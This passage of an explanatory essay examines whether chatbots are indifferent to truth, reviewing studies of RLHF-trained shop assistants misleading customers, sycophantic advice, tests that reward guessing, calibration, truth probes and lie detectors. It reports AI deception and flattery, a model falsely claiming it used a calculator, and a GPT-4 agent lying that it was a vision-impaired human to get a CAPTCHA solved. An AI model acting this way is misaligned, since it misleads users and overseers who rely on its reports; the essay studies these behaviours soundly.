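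The researchers compared two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table gives the percentage of replies that said the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 76.5 | 94.5 | 87.5 | 97.8 |
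| No information | 22.3 | 79.1 | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Feature absent | 18.8 | 70.9 | 11.8 | 67.9 |

Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b was about seven times as likely to claim that a product had a feature when it did as when it didn't. After RLHF, it was only about 1.4 times as likely, so a customer could learn only a little from the assistant's "yes". Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

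These figures compare what the assistant claimed with the facts it had. To measure indifference to truth, Liang and colleagues also compared its claims with its own apparent beliefs. They asked the model a multiple-choice question about whether a product had the feature, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is then

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(q(1 − q)).

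Here M₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, M₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, s is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. r is the correlation between the model's claims and its beliefs. Suppose a model says "true" half the time, with M₁ at 0.8, M₀ at 0.3 and s at 0.3. Then r is about 0.83 and the index is 0.17. If M₁ falls to 0.6 and M₀ rises to 0.5, r drops to 0.17 and the index rises to 0.83, because the model's claims are now only weakly correlated with its beliefs.

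The index follows Frankfurt quite closely. An honest model with mistaken beliefs scores low, and so does a consistent liar, whose claims run opposite to its beliefs (r close to −1). RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly stopped reporting what they knew about the products, rather than become confused about them. That conclusion depends on whether the probability a model assigns to "yes" counts as a belief, which is a question about what goes on inside the model.

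They also counted four kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric is fluent talk without substance. Paltering is using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its high risk. Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, and unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence. In the shop, RLHF increased empty rhetoric by 39.8 per cent, paltering by 57.8 per cent, weasel words by 26.8 per cent and unverified claims by 55.6 per cent. The share of replies with the top satisfaction rating also rose by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent.

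Paltering was the most harmful kind of language after RLHF. The researchers estimated how much each kind reduced the value of what customers chose, and the loss from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale. Unverified claims were about as harmful as before, and weasel words no longer had a significant effect.

RLHF had smaller effects outside the shopping scenarios. The team wrote another 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant, such as a financial adviser promoting a risky fund or a car salesman with a misfiring car. In these, each kind of misleading language rose by 8 to 10 per cent. On political questions, the increases ranged from 4 to 10 per cent.

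They used the same 2,400 scenarios to test chain-of-thought prompting, telling a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This consistently increased empty rhetoric and paltering. In GPT-4o-mini's replies, empty rhetoric rose by 20.9 per cent and paltering by 11.5 per cent. Reasoning at length about how to sell a bad car may make a model better at selling it. Most models used fewer weasel words. Unverified claims rose by 16.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70b. When the instructions also told a model to serve a company's interests alongside the user's, all four kinds of bullshit increased.

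### How much does the experiment prove?

The counts of misleading language are the weakest part of *Machine Bullshit*. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, labelled the replies, and Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to label a sample for comparison. They hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

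The judge agreed with the majority of raters in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, and in every case where at least 80 per cent of the raters agreed with each other. In a further study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning and accepted its verdicts about nine times in ten, though the researchers acknowledge that reading the reasoning probably influenced the participants. The judge's labels may be sensible, but when people disagree this much, it isn't clear that there is one correct count.

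The definition of weasel words is a particular problem because it can cover accurate statements as well as misleading ones. The judge's instructions list "some", "many", "might" and "could" as examples. An assistant with no information about a television misleads a customer by saying that it "might" have the feature she needs, but "some economists think" may accurately report a disagreement. On questions of political opinion, the judge found weasel words in 36 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies and 83 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. Some of these may be evasions, and others may be the caution that DeVilling wants chatbots to show.

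The Bullshit Index also works less well outside the shopping scenarios. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987 on scenarios that tested whether the reply disclosed a stated weakness. These scores are probably less alarming than they look, because the prompt stated the weakness each time. The model's belief should therefore have been high throughout, and when beliefs barely vary, their correlation with anything else tends to be low, which raises the index. The results also appear to contain an error, since the correlation printed beside the index of 0.952 is −0.48, but the formula requires a magnitude of 0.048.

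These problems don't much affect the main result. People can disagree about whether a sentence is empty rhetoric, but they can usually tell whether the assistant claimed that a television has an OLED screen, and the researchers had the product information to check such claims. It is less clear how far the result applies to other systems. The researchers put only two small models through RLHF, and rewarded them for the immediate satisfaction of shoppers who saw only prices. If customers had rated the assistant after unpacking their televisions, they would have marked it down for false promises. The experiment supports DeVilling's view for answers that people can't check when they rate them, but not his claim that RLHF gives truth no weight at all.

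### Flattery in personal advice

A user who asks for advice about a quarrel may never find out that the answer was wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-5, according to Futurism's *Leading AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT and Claude Remain Incredibly Sycophantic*.

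The researchers used about 3,000 general requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes one post whose writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors were expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

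Across these two sets, the models affirmed what the user had done 49 per cent more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, since 49 is the average of the two gaps reported in an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). The gap was 47 points on the general requests, where people affirmed the user 39 per cent of the time, and 51 points on the Reddit posts, where the human figure was zero because of how the researchers had chosen the posts. In a third set of more than 6,500 statements describing harmful, deceitful or irresponsible actions, the models endorsed the conduct 47 per cent of the time.

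The human responses used for comparison come from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, so they aren't a neutral standard, and the researchers note that they probably reflect American norms. Still, the forum's users had judged against all 2,000 writers, and the models sided with about half of them.

The team ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants to find out how this affects users. The 2025 version describes two of them. In one, 804 people read a dilemma and then an AI reply that either affirmed the behaviour described or agreed with the human verdict against it. Those who read the affirming reply rated the behaviour about two points higher on a seven-point scale of rightness and were 28 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

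In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds with an AI that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic AI raised their belief that they were in the right by about one point and lowered their willingness to make repairs by 10 per cent. The researchers recorded only stated intentions and didn't follow participants to see whether they apologised.

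Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. This suggests how RLHF could produce flattery, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test this by training a model on the ratings. Liang and colleagues did train models for satisfaction, in the imaginary shop, and the models learned to promise features that products didn't have.

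Users may not notice the flattery. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?* reports that participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs as equally objective. According to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, Lee told reporters that making the delivery more neutral while keeping the content the same made no difference to the results. Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the study by pointing to their recent work on reducing sycophancy.

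The experiment with written dilemmas compared a group that read praise with one that read criticism, so it can't show how much each contributed to the difference. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) separates the two better by comparing an affirming AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives and, in two of its studies, also with one that challenges the user. It also points out that researchers use "sycophancy" for several things, including agreeing with false statements, supporting a user's politics and failing to question how she describes her situation. A model could improve on one of these and not on the others.

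### Rewards for correct answers, and for guesses

Training on tasks with checkable answers is the clearest case in which developers reward more than approval, since an elegant explanation won't help code that fails its tests. In one comparison by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which its developers had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1.

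But rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't reward it for answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and each can reliably answer 60. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 of the 40 right and scores 70. It scores higher despite giving 30 false answers, because the test gives zero for both a false answer and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent tests of language models and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that optimising models for such tests encourages guessing.

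A right-or-wrong mark also can't distinguish knowledge from luck. This grading does reward truth, but it can reward bullshit too, because Anna's colleague would get full marks for a guess that happened to be right.

Kalai and colleagues propose a different scoring rule. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

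p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper states the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A model that is 80 per cent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70 per cent it can expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should say "I don't know". With t at zero there is no penalty, and guessing never scores worse than saying "I don't know". In the test of 100 questions, a penalty of 3 would leave the cautious model with 60 points and the guesser with 70 − 90 = −20.

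The proposed rule applies to DeVilling's complaint as well as Kalai's. DeVilling says that even training which rewards correct steps of reasoning penalises "I don't know" along the way. With the rule, developers could reward a model for declining to answer without relying on raters to approve of it. They would still need an answer key, and the rule doesn't specify how a model should word an answer that it is only 80 per cent sure of.

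Giving chatbots a search tool reduces false answers, but when the search finds nothing useful, a right-or-wrong test still favours guessing. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests for this by asking models about concepts that don't exist, so any confident explanation must be made up. It finds that models treat these concepts much as they treat rare real ones. This matters in medicine and law, where specialised terms are common and users often can't tell an obscure term from a fictitious one.

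The wrong birthdays that Kalai and colleagues collected date from May 2025, and the models in *Machine Bullshit* are older. These results show how training can encourage guessing or false promises, but they aren't error rates for the chatbots people use in late 2026. A current error rate would also need to include the share of questions the model declined to answer. Comparing accuracy alone, 70 per cent against 60, would favour the guesser in the example above, even though all of its false answers were to questions where the other chatbot answered "I don't know".

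## Do models keep track of what is true?

What developers reward is only indirect evidence of what a model learns. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest that a model trained to predict text might track truth because doing so helps it predict. They compare this to natural selection, which favours organisms that leave more descendants, whatever they believe, yet humans track the truth about some things as a by-product. Some sceptics think that next-word prediction leaves no room for truth. The paper quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches the goal. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise deny that training a model only to predict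 words prevents it from representing the world.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes one way this could happen. Suppose the training text consists of pairs of statements about capitals, and each writer either gets both right or picks both at random. After "The capital of France is Paris", a model should give a high probability to the correct capital in the next statement. After "The capital of France is Lima", it does better to spread its probability over many cities. A model that represents whether the first statement was true will therefore predict the second one better. When the researchers trained a model on such an artificial world, it came to separate true statements from false ones internally, much as large models do. Real text is messier, but it has a similar pattern to the extent that reliable writers stay reliable from one sentence to the next.

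### Do a model's probabilities match its record?

A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often it is right. Researchers often measure miscalibration by "expected calibration error", the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90 per cent confidence but gets only 35 of them right. Its confidence on those answers is 20 percentage points too high. If it is perfectly calibrated on another 50 answers, its expected calibration error across all 100 is 10 points.

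A model can be calibrated without having any useful information, for example by giving every option 25 per cent on questions with four options. Researchers therefore also check whether right answers get higher probabilities than wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every right answer got a higher probability than every wrong one.

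Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The options were lettered so that each answer was a single token. If the models had written out their answers, they might have divided their probability between phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". In the lettered format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. Their calibration improved when the prompt included a few worked examples and worsened when the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above".

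The team also had models write their own answers to questions in trivia, arithmetic and programming, then estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones, although they tended to be too high. Showing a model several of its other attempts at the same question improved its estimates.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before proposing any answer. The predicted chance of success rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question. These predictions might only reflect how hard the question is for anyone, so they compared two models of similar ability that were trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's. The predictions were also poorly calibrated on kinds of questions that weren't covered when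 the models were trained to predict their success.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing in a model has anything to do with truth. But they mostly come from models trained only to predict the next word, and the models people consult have had further training. Kadavath and colleagues found that models looked miscalibrated after RLHF, but that adjusting the temperature made them fairly well calibrated again on several tests. Changing the temperature adds no information about which answers are right, so that information must have still been in the models after RLHF, even though their probabilities were miscalibrated.

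*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, among others, as evidence that models are generally well calibrated before post-training and much less so after it. It also finds that post-trained models are overconfident specifically when they assess their own answers. Asking a model to state its confidence in words doesn't reliably solve this, perhaps because the model imitates the way people talk about uncertainty. A statement like "I'm 95 per cent sure" may therefore be a worse guide to an answer's reliability than the model's internal numbers could be.

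### Can researchers find truth inside a model?

When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. To look for information about truth, researchers give the model statements they have labelled true or false and record the activations at the end of each statement. They then train a small program, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations alone. They usually train it on 80 per cent of the statements and test it on the rest. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) finds, like earlier work, that probes are most accurate on a model's middle layers.

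One simple kind of probe uses the difference between two averages. Suppose a model had only two activations per statement, averaging (4, 1) for true statements and (2, 1) for false ones. Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction (2, 0), and the midpoint between the averages is (3, 1). A new statement with activations (3.8, 5) differs from the midpoint by (0.8, 4). Multiplying each number in this difference by the matching number in the direction and adding the products gives 0.8 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 1.6. The result is positive, so the probe labels the statement true.

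Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a more complicated probe on statements about several topics and tested it on a topic they had left out. The probe was right 60 to 80 per cent of the time, while asking the model whether the statements were true gave the right answer at most 56 per cent of the time. The probe was also more reliable than the probability the model assigned to a sentence, which depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are.

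Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubted that such probes had found belief. Azaria and Mitchell's statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probe had some training on other negated sentences. A probe that had only learned to detect how closely "Paris" and "France" are associated would fail this way, because they are just as closely associated in the negated sentence.

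Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their experiments on Meta's Llama-2 models with this objection in mind. They used simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and added negated versions of the city and word statements to help separate truth from likely wording. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70b gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Truth and log probability had a correlation of −0.63 across the negated statements about cities, compared with 0.85 across the positive versions.

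Marks and Tegmark trained some probes only to tell likely text from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on some of the negated statements. But they trained other probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the corresponding "smaller than" statements. In the two larger models, these probes were over 95 per cent accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. It is hard to see how a probe could do that by learning about numbers or particular words.

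Marks and Tegmark also tested whether changing the activations changed what the model wrote. They gave it translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by an unlabelled one, and recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Then they added the probe's truth direction to the activations for false statements. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones. In Llama-2-13b, a direction found from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. If the original averages were 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, this would mean that the average for false statements rose to 0.56. Subtracting the direction from true statements scored 0.97, where 1 means that the model labelled them false as confidently as it labelled false ones.

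A direction derived from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same experiment, even though it was poor at sorting true statements from false ones overall. Marks and Tegmark say they can't explain why it worked so well. The experiment shows that these directions affect the model's verdict, but a direction can do that even if it doesn't represent only truth.

Probes have since become better at handling negation. *Truth is Universal* reports 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a related method that separates a general truth direction from one that reverses when a statement contains "not". It finds the general direction in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, using 1,416 statements about cities and Spanish words. Applied unchanged to 200 new statements in each of 15 models, this direction had an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00. Further fine-tuning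 of the models did not make the probe worse.

### When is it a belief?

A probe can be accurate without detecting anything that should count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like representation, and say that a representation can meet each one to varying degrees.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about simple facts the model should have learned. Accuracy isn't enough by itself because other properties coincide with truth on such facts. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners, so a probe may have picked up one of those properties instead of truth.

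Coherence means that the representation marks related statements consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent representation will treat "even" and "odd" as opposites. Coherence isn't enough to show that a model tracks truth, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent.

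Uniformity means the same way of reading the representation works across subjects, from cities to the qualities of job applicants. Without it, we can't use a probe that works on settled facts to learn what a model represents on other subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's finding that the truth direction sometimes differed between statements about cities and the negations of those statements.

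Use means that the model relies on the representation to decide what to write. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation. Marks and Tegmark ran a similar experiment, although they only asked the model to label statements as true or false.

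On this evidence, large models do quite well on accuracy for simple facts, and reasonably well on use. It is much less clear whether they do well enough on uniformity. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models play characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. It used 8,916 responses to test whether eight existing probes would flag the characters' falsehoods or follow the characters' beliefs. Many of the probes failed, particularly when they had to compare correct and incorrect answers from the same character.

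*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studies false statements that people of a past era believed. Its truth probe worked well on ordinary facts in chat conversations, with an AUC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B, but the paper warns that the probe may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. The paper also reports that the direction separating these past beliefs from other falsehoods was almost unrelated to the truth direction. This suggests that a model can represent what a character would accept separately from what is true, which makes it harder to say which of the two is the model's own belief.

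Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, ran a stricter test of four lie detectors, using 13 models whose training had given them hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. He confirmed these beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. All four detectors had worked better on more capable models when the prompt told the models to lie. On the 13 models, the three detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. The fourth, which judged the written reasoning, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

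A probe may fail because researchers trained it on the wrong examples, not because the model lacks information about truth. A probe that succeeds on the facts it was tested on doesn't establish what the model represents about other statements. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can't check a probe's accuracy on statements like "humans have free will" or "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", because informed people disagree about them. If a probe labelled one of these statements true, that might mean only that many people in the training text believe it.

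### Recognising a name and knowing an answer

Probes look for truth across many statements. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) instead traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, arrived at particular answers. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, built a more readable substitute for part of the model from 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. They used it to identify which features had led to an answer, then strengthened or weakened those features in the original model to see whether the answer changed. They got a satisfying result for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their published cases show what can happen in a model but not how often.

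In one case, the researchers gave the model the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it replied with an apology that it had no definite record of him. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Other features, which respond to familiar names, suppress this default. This happened when the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, and the model answered "Basketball".

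Strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty. This is good evidence that something in the model distinguishes the two cases and affects what it writes. But these effects required large changes, and strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. The researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

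The mechanism can also go wrong. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, even though it didn't have the answer. When the researchers weakened these features enough, the model declined to answer. A check that usually prevents invented answers seems to have broken down here, so Landes's objection that the word "hallucination" suggests a breakdown doesn't seem to apply to this case.

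Lindsey and colleagues also examined whether the steps a model writes out match how it gets its answer. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it used the square root of 64, as it wrote. It couldn't calculate the cosine of 23,423 directly, so it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave a number. The researchers found no sign of a calculation, and describe this as "bullshitting in the sense of Frankfurt". They add that their method is incomplete and may have missed a calculation.

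In a variation on this problem, the user said that he had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8. This happens to be fairly close to the correct value, about 0.76 if the angle is in radians. But when the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working changed to match it. When they suggested different answers to the square-root problem, the model still always found that the square root of 64 is 8.

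### Having information about truth, using it and caring about it

The evidence suggests that whether a model is indifferent to the truth depends on the answer. When a model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, or works out the square root of 64, it uses information about what is true, so the charge of indifference doesn't fit. The charge doesn't fit the reply about Michael Batkin either, because the model lacked the information and its reply indicated this.

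The charge of bullshitting fits better when a model has the relevant information but doesn't use it. Liang and colleagues trained models to act as shop assistants and satisfy customers. The Bullshit Index compares these models' claims with the probabilities they assign. If those probabilities count as information about the products, the models may be an example.

Inventing a cosine also fits the charge of bullshitting, for a different reason. The model had no information about the answer and gave one anyway, like Anna's colleague, who said "three o'clock" without looking at his calendar. The Karpathy answer is less clear. The model also invented it, but it has a check against inventions that failed in this case, which makes the answer a little more like an honest mistake.

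A model can also use information about truth to mislead. Marks and Tegmark recount a case from OpenAI's GPT-4 report in which a GPT-4 agent needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the person it was a vision-impaired human. On Frankfurt's account, this looks more like a lie than bullshit, because the agent took the truth into account when it made up its false claim.

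Hicks, Humphries and Slater could accept all these findings and still say that representing truth isn't the same as caring about it. An advertiser who hides a product's poor safety record knows the truth about it. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would help a model whether it was trying to inform people or deceive them. So meeting their standard of use can't show that a model cares about truth.

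We often judge whether people care about the truth by what they do when it is inconvenient. The evidence from models is mixed. Liang and colleagues' assistants gave up accuracy when satisfying customers required it, as a defender of the critique would predict. But Claude 3.5 Haiku kept to the correct square root when the user suggested a different answer, and went along with the user only when it couldn't do the calculation. A defender could reply that training had rewarded correct arithmetic more than agreement, and the circuit tracing doesn't rule that out.

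The reply is therefore sound as a point about whether models care about truth, and no evidence from probes or circuits could refute it. But the charge of "bullshit" is then purely about motives. It gives no reason to expect Claude to get the square root of 64 wrong, or to think that Claude would have written 8 whatever the right answer was.

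## Can a source that does not care about truth still be evidence?

A thermometer doesn't care about the truth, but people still learn the temperature from it. As Petruzella observes in *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), we check its calibration, not its honesty. If chatbots can inform people in the same way, they could be worth consulting even if, as Hicks, Humphries and Slater claim, everything they write is bullshit. Landes thinks we can learn from bullshit only where we can confirm it ourselves. His argument depends on comparing a liar with a bullshitter.

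### Two friends who say they slept badly

Landes imagines a friend who is obsessed with passing as an insomniac and always claims to have slept less than he did. If the friend says he slept three hours, anyone who knows this can infer that he slept longer. In a second version, the friend has no idea how long he slept and says "three hours" because it seems like a low number, so his listener can't infer anything about his sleep. Landes's explanation is that lying, unlike bullshit, has "by definition some connection to the truth".

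He is right about both friends, but the explanation needs correcting. A lie is connected to what the liar believes, which may be false. If the first friend slept for two hours but thinks he slept for five, he might still say "three", and his listener would wrongly infer that he slept for more than three. The listener also has to know whether he tends to understate or overstate. If he understated his sleep to some people and overstated it to others, someone who didn't know which group she was in would learn very little from his answer.

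The second friend's answer is useless because nothing connects the number he gives with how long he slept. His indifference to the truth doesn't imply that there is no connection. Suppose he wears a watch that records his sleep, and when people ask, he reads out whatever it shows because that is easier than making up a number. He would do this just as readily if the watch were broken, so he is as indifferent to the truth as before. But if the watch works, his listener can learn from him how long he slept.

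A chatbot's training or its search tool might connect its answers with the facts in the same way.

### How far should an answer change a listener's mind?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the point more exact. Take some invented figures. Anna thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the railway has cancelled her evening train, and she consults a source that reports a cancellation in 90 per cent of the cases where there is one and 20 per cent of the cases where there isn't. If it reports a cancellation, the probability that her train is cancelled becomes

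(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

Another source reports a cancellation 60 per cent of the time whether or not there is one. Its report leaves the probability of a cancellation at 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.5, so Anna has learned nothing. A habitual liar might report a cancellation 10 per cent of the time when there is one and 80 per cent of the time when there isn't. His report would lower the probability to 0.05 / 0.45, or about 0.11, so Anna should go to the station.

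The calculation uses Anna's starting probability and the source's two rates, not the source's aims. If a conscientious clerk and an electronic board have the same two rates, Anna should be equally confident whichever she consults. Her starting probability can matter a great deal, though. If she had thought there was a 5 per cent chance of a cancellation, a report from the first source would have raised it to just 19 per cent.

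The same calculation shows how much less a customer could learn from the assistant's claims after it was trained for user satisfaction in the imaginary shop that Liang and colleagues used as a test. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the cheapest television has the screen she wants. Before the training, the Llama-3-8b assistant's claim that it has that screen should have raised her estimate to about 88 per cent. After the training, the same claim should have raised it to only 59 per cent. We can calculate both figures without knowing whether the assistant cared about the truth at either stage.

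A source's aims can still be evidence of how reliable it is. If all Anna knows about a colleague is that he doesn't care whether he is right, she should suspect that he says much the same thing whatever the facts are. She learns nothing about an electronic board's reliability from the fact that it doesn't care, since no board does. Aims also help predict what a source will do when conditions change. If the railway's computer fails, a conscientious clerk may ring the control room, while the board may go on showing the last information it received. A critic could therefore reasonably say that a chatbot's good record is less reassuring when no concern for truth lies behind it. That is a reason to check how the chatbot performs in new conditions, but it doesn't show that its record is worthless.

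### A teacher who doesn't believe what she teaches

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a speaker whose words are more reliable than her beliefs. Carter and Nickel quote the example in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Stella, a schoolteacher, believes in creationism on faith. She recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it, and she thinks her duty as a teacher is to present what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, but her pupils do, because she said it. Lackey thinks the pupils know it because Stella's words are reliable.

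Lackey uses her example to challenge the view that a speaker can't pass on knowledge she doesn't have. The philosopher Paul Faulkner replies that someone earlier must have had the knowledge, such as the biologists whose work Stella learned from. Carter and Nickel answer with a case in which nobody did. Three religious physicists expect to show that a certain particle doesn't exist, because its existence would contradict their faith. One of them observes the particle, the other two repeat the experiment as referees, and a journal publishes the result. None of the three believes the result, and neither does Stella, but she teaches it to her physics class. It seems strange to deny that the class learns something.

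Chatbots may not need this stronger case. Many of the people who wrote a chatbot's training text knew that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, so when the chatbot says so, its statement could meet Faulkner's condition if training counts as a link in the chain.

Still, Stella's case supports the reliability reply less than it first appears to. She doesn't believe what she says about evolution, but she takes care that it agrees with the evidence, so she isn't a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense. Her case shows that a source can inform people without believing what it says, but not that it can do so without caring whether it is right.

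The philosopher Robert Audi raises an objection that brings the example closer to chatbots. As Carter and Nickel explain it, Audi supposes that the teacher would teach anything the school required, true or false. He thinks pupils who rely on her word alone would then lack knowledge. If they also had reason to think the school requires only what is true, they would have knowledge, but not purely from her testimony.

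A chatbot user is in much the same position as these pupils. The chatbot's answer depends on what its developers trained it to say, so the user needs a reason to think that this training produces true answers to questions like hers. Whether what she learns counts as testimony makes little difference to whether she should act on it.

### What does a speaker's word add?

Other philosophers think that treating a speaker like a thermometer misses what is distinctive about being told something. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. On his account, known as the assurance view, someone who tells Anna that the meeting is at two takes responsibility for the truth of what he says. This gives her a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does.

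A photograph of a flooded kitchen is evidence of a flood whether or not anyone meant Anna to see it, but a sketch of one gives her a reason to believe there was a flood only if she thinks the person who drew it was telling her about one.

If a language model can't take responsibility for anything, it can't give this kind of reason, though perhaps its developer could. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, quotes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who says that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, but not the computer. But a company that warns its customers to check its chatbot's answers is hardly vouching for each answer.

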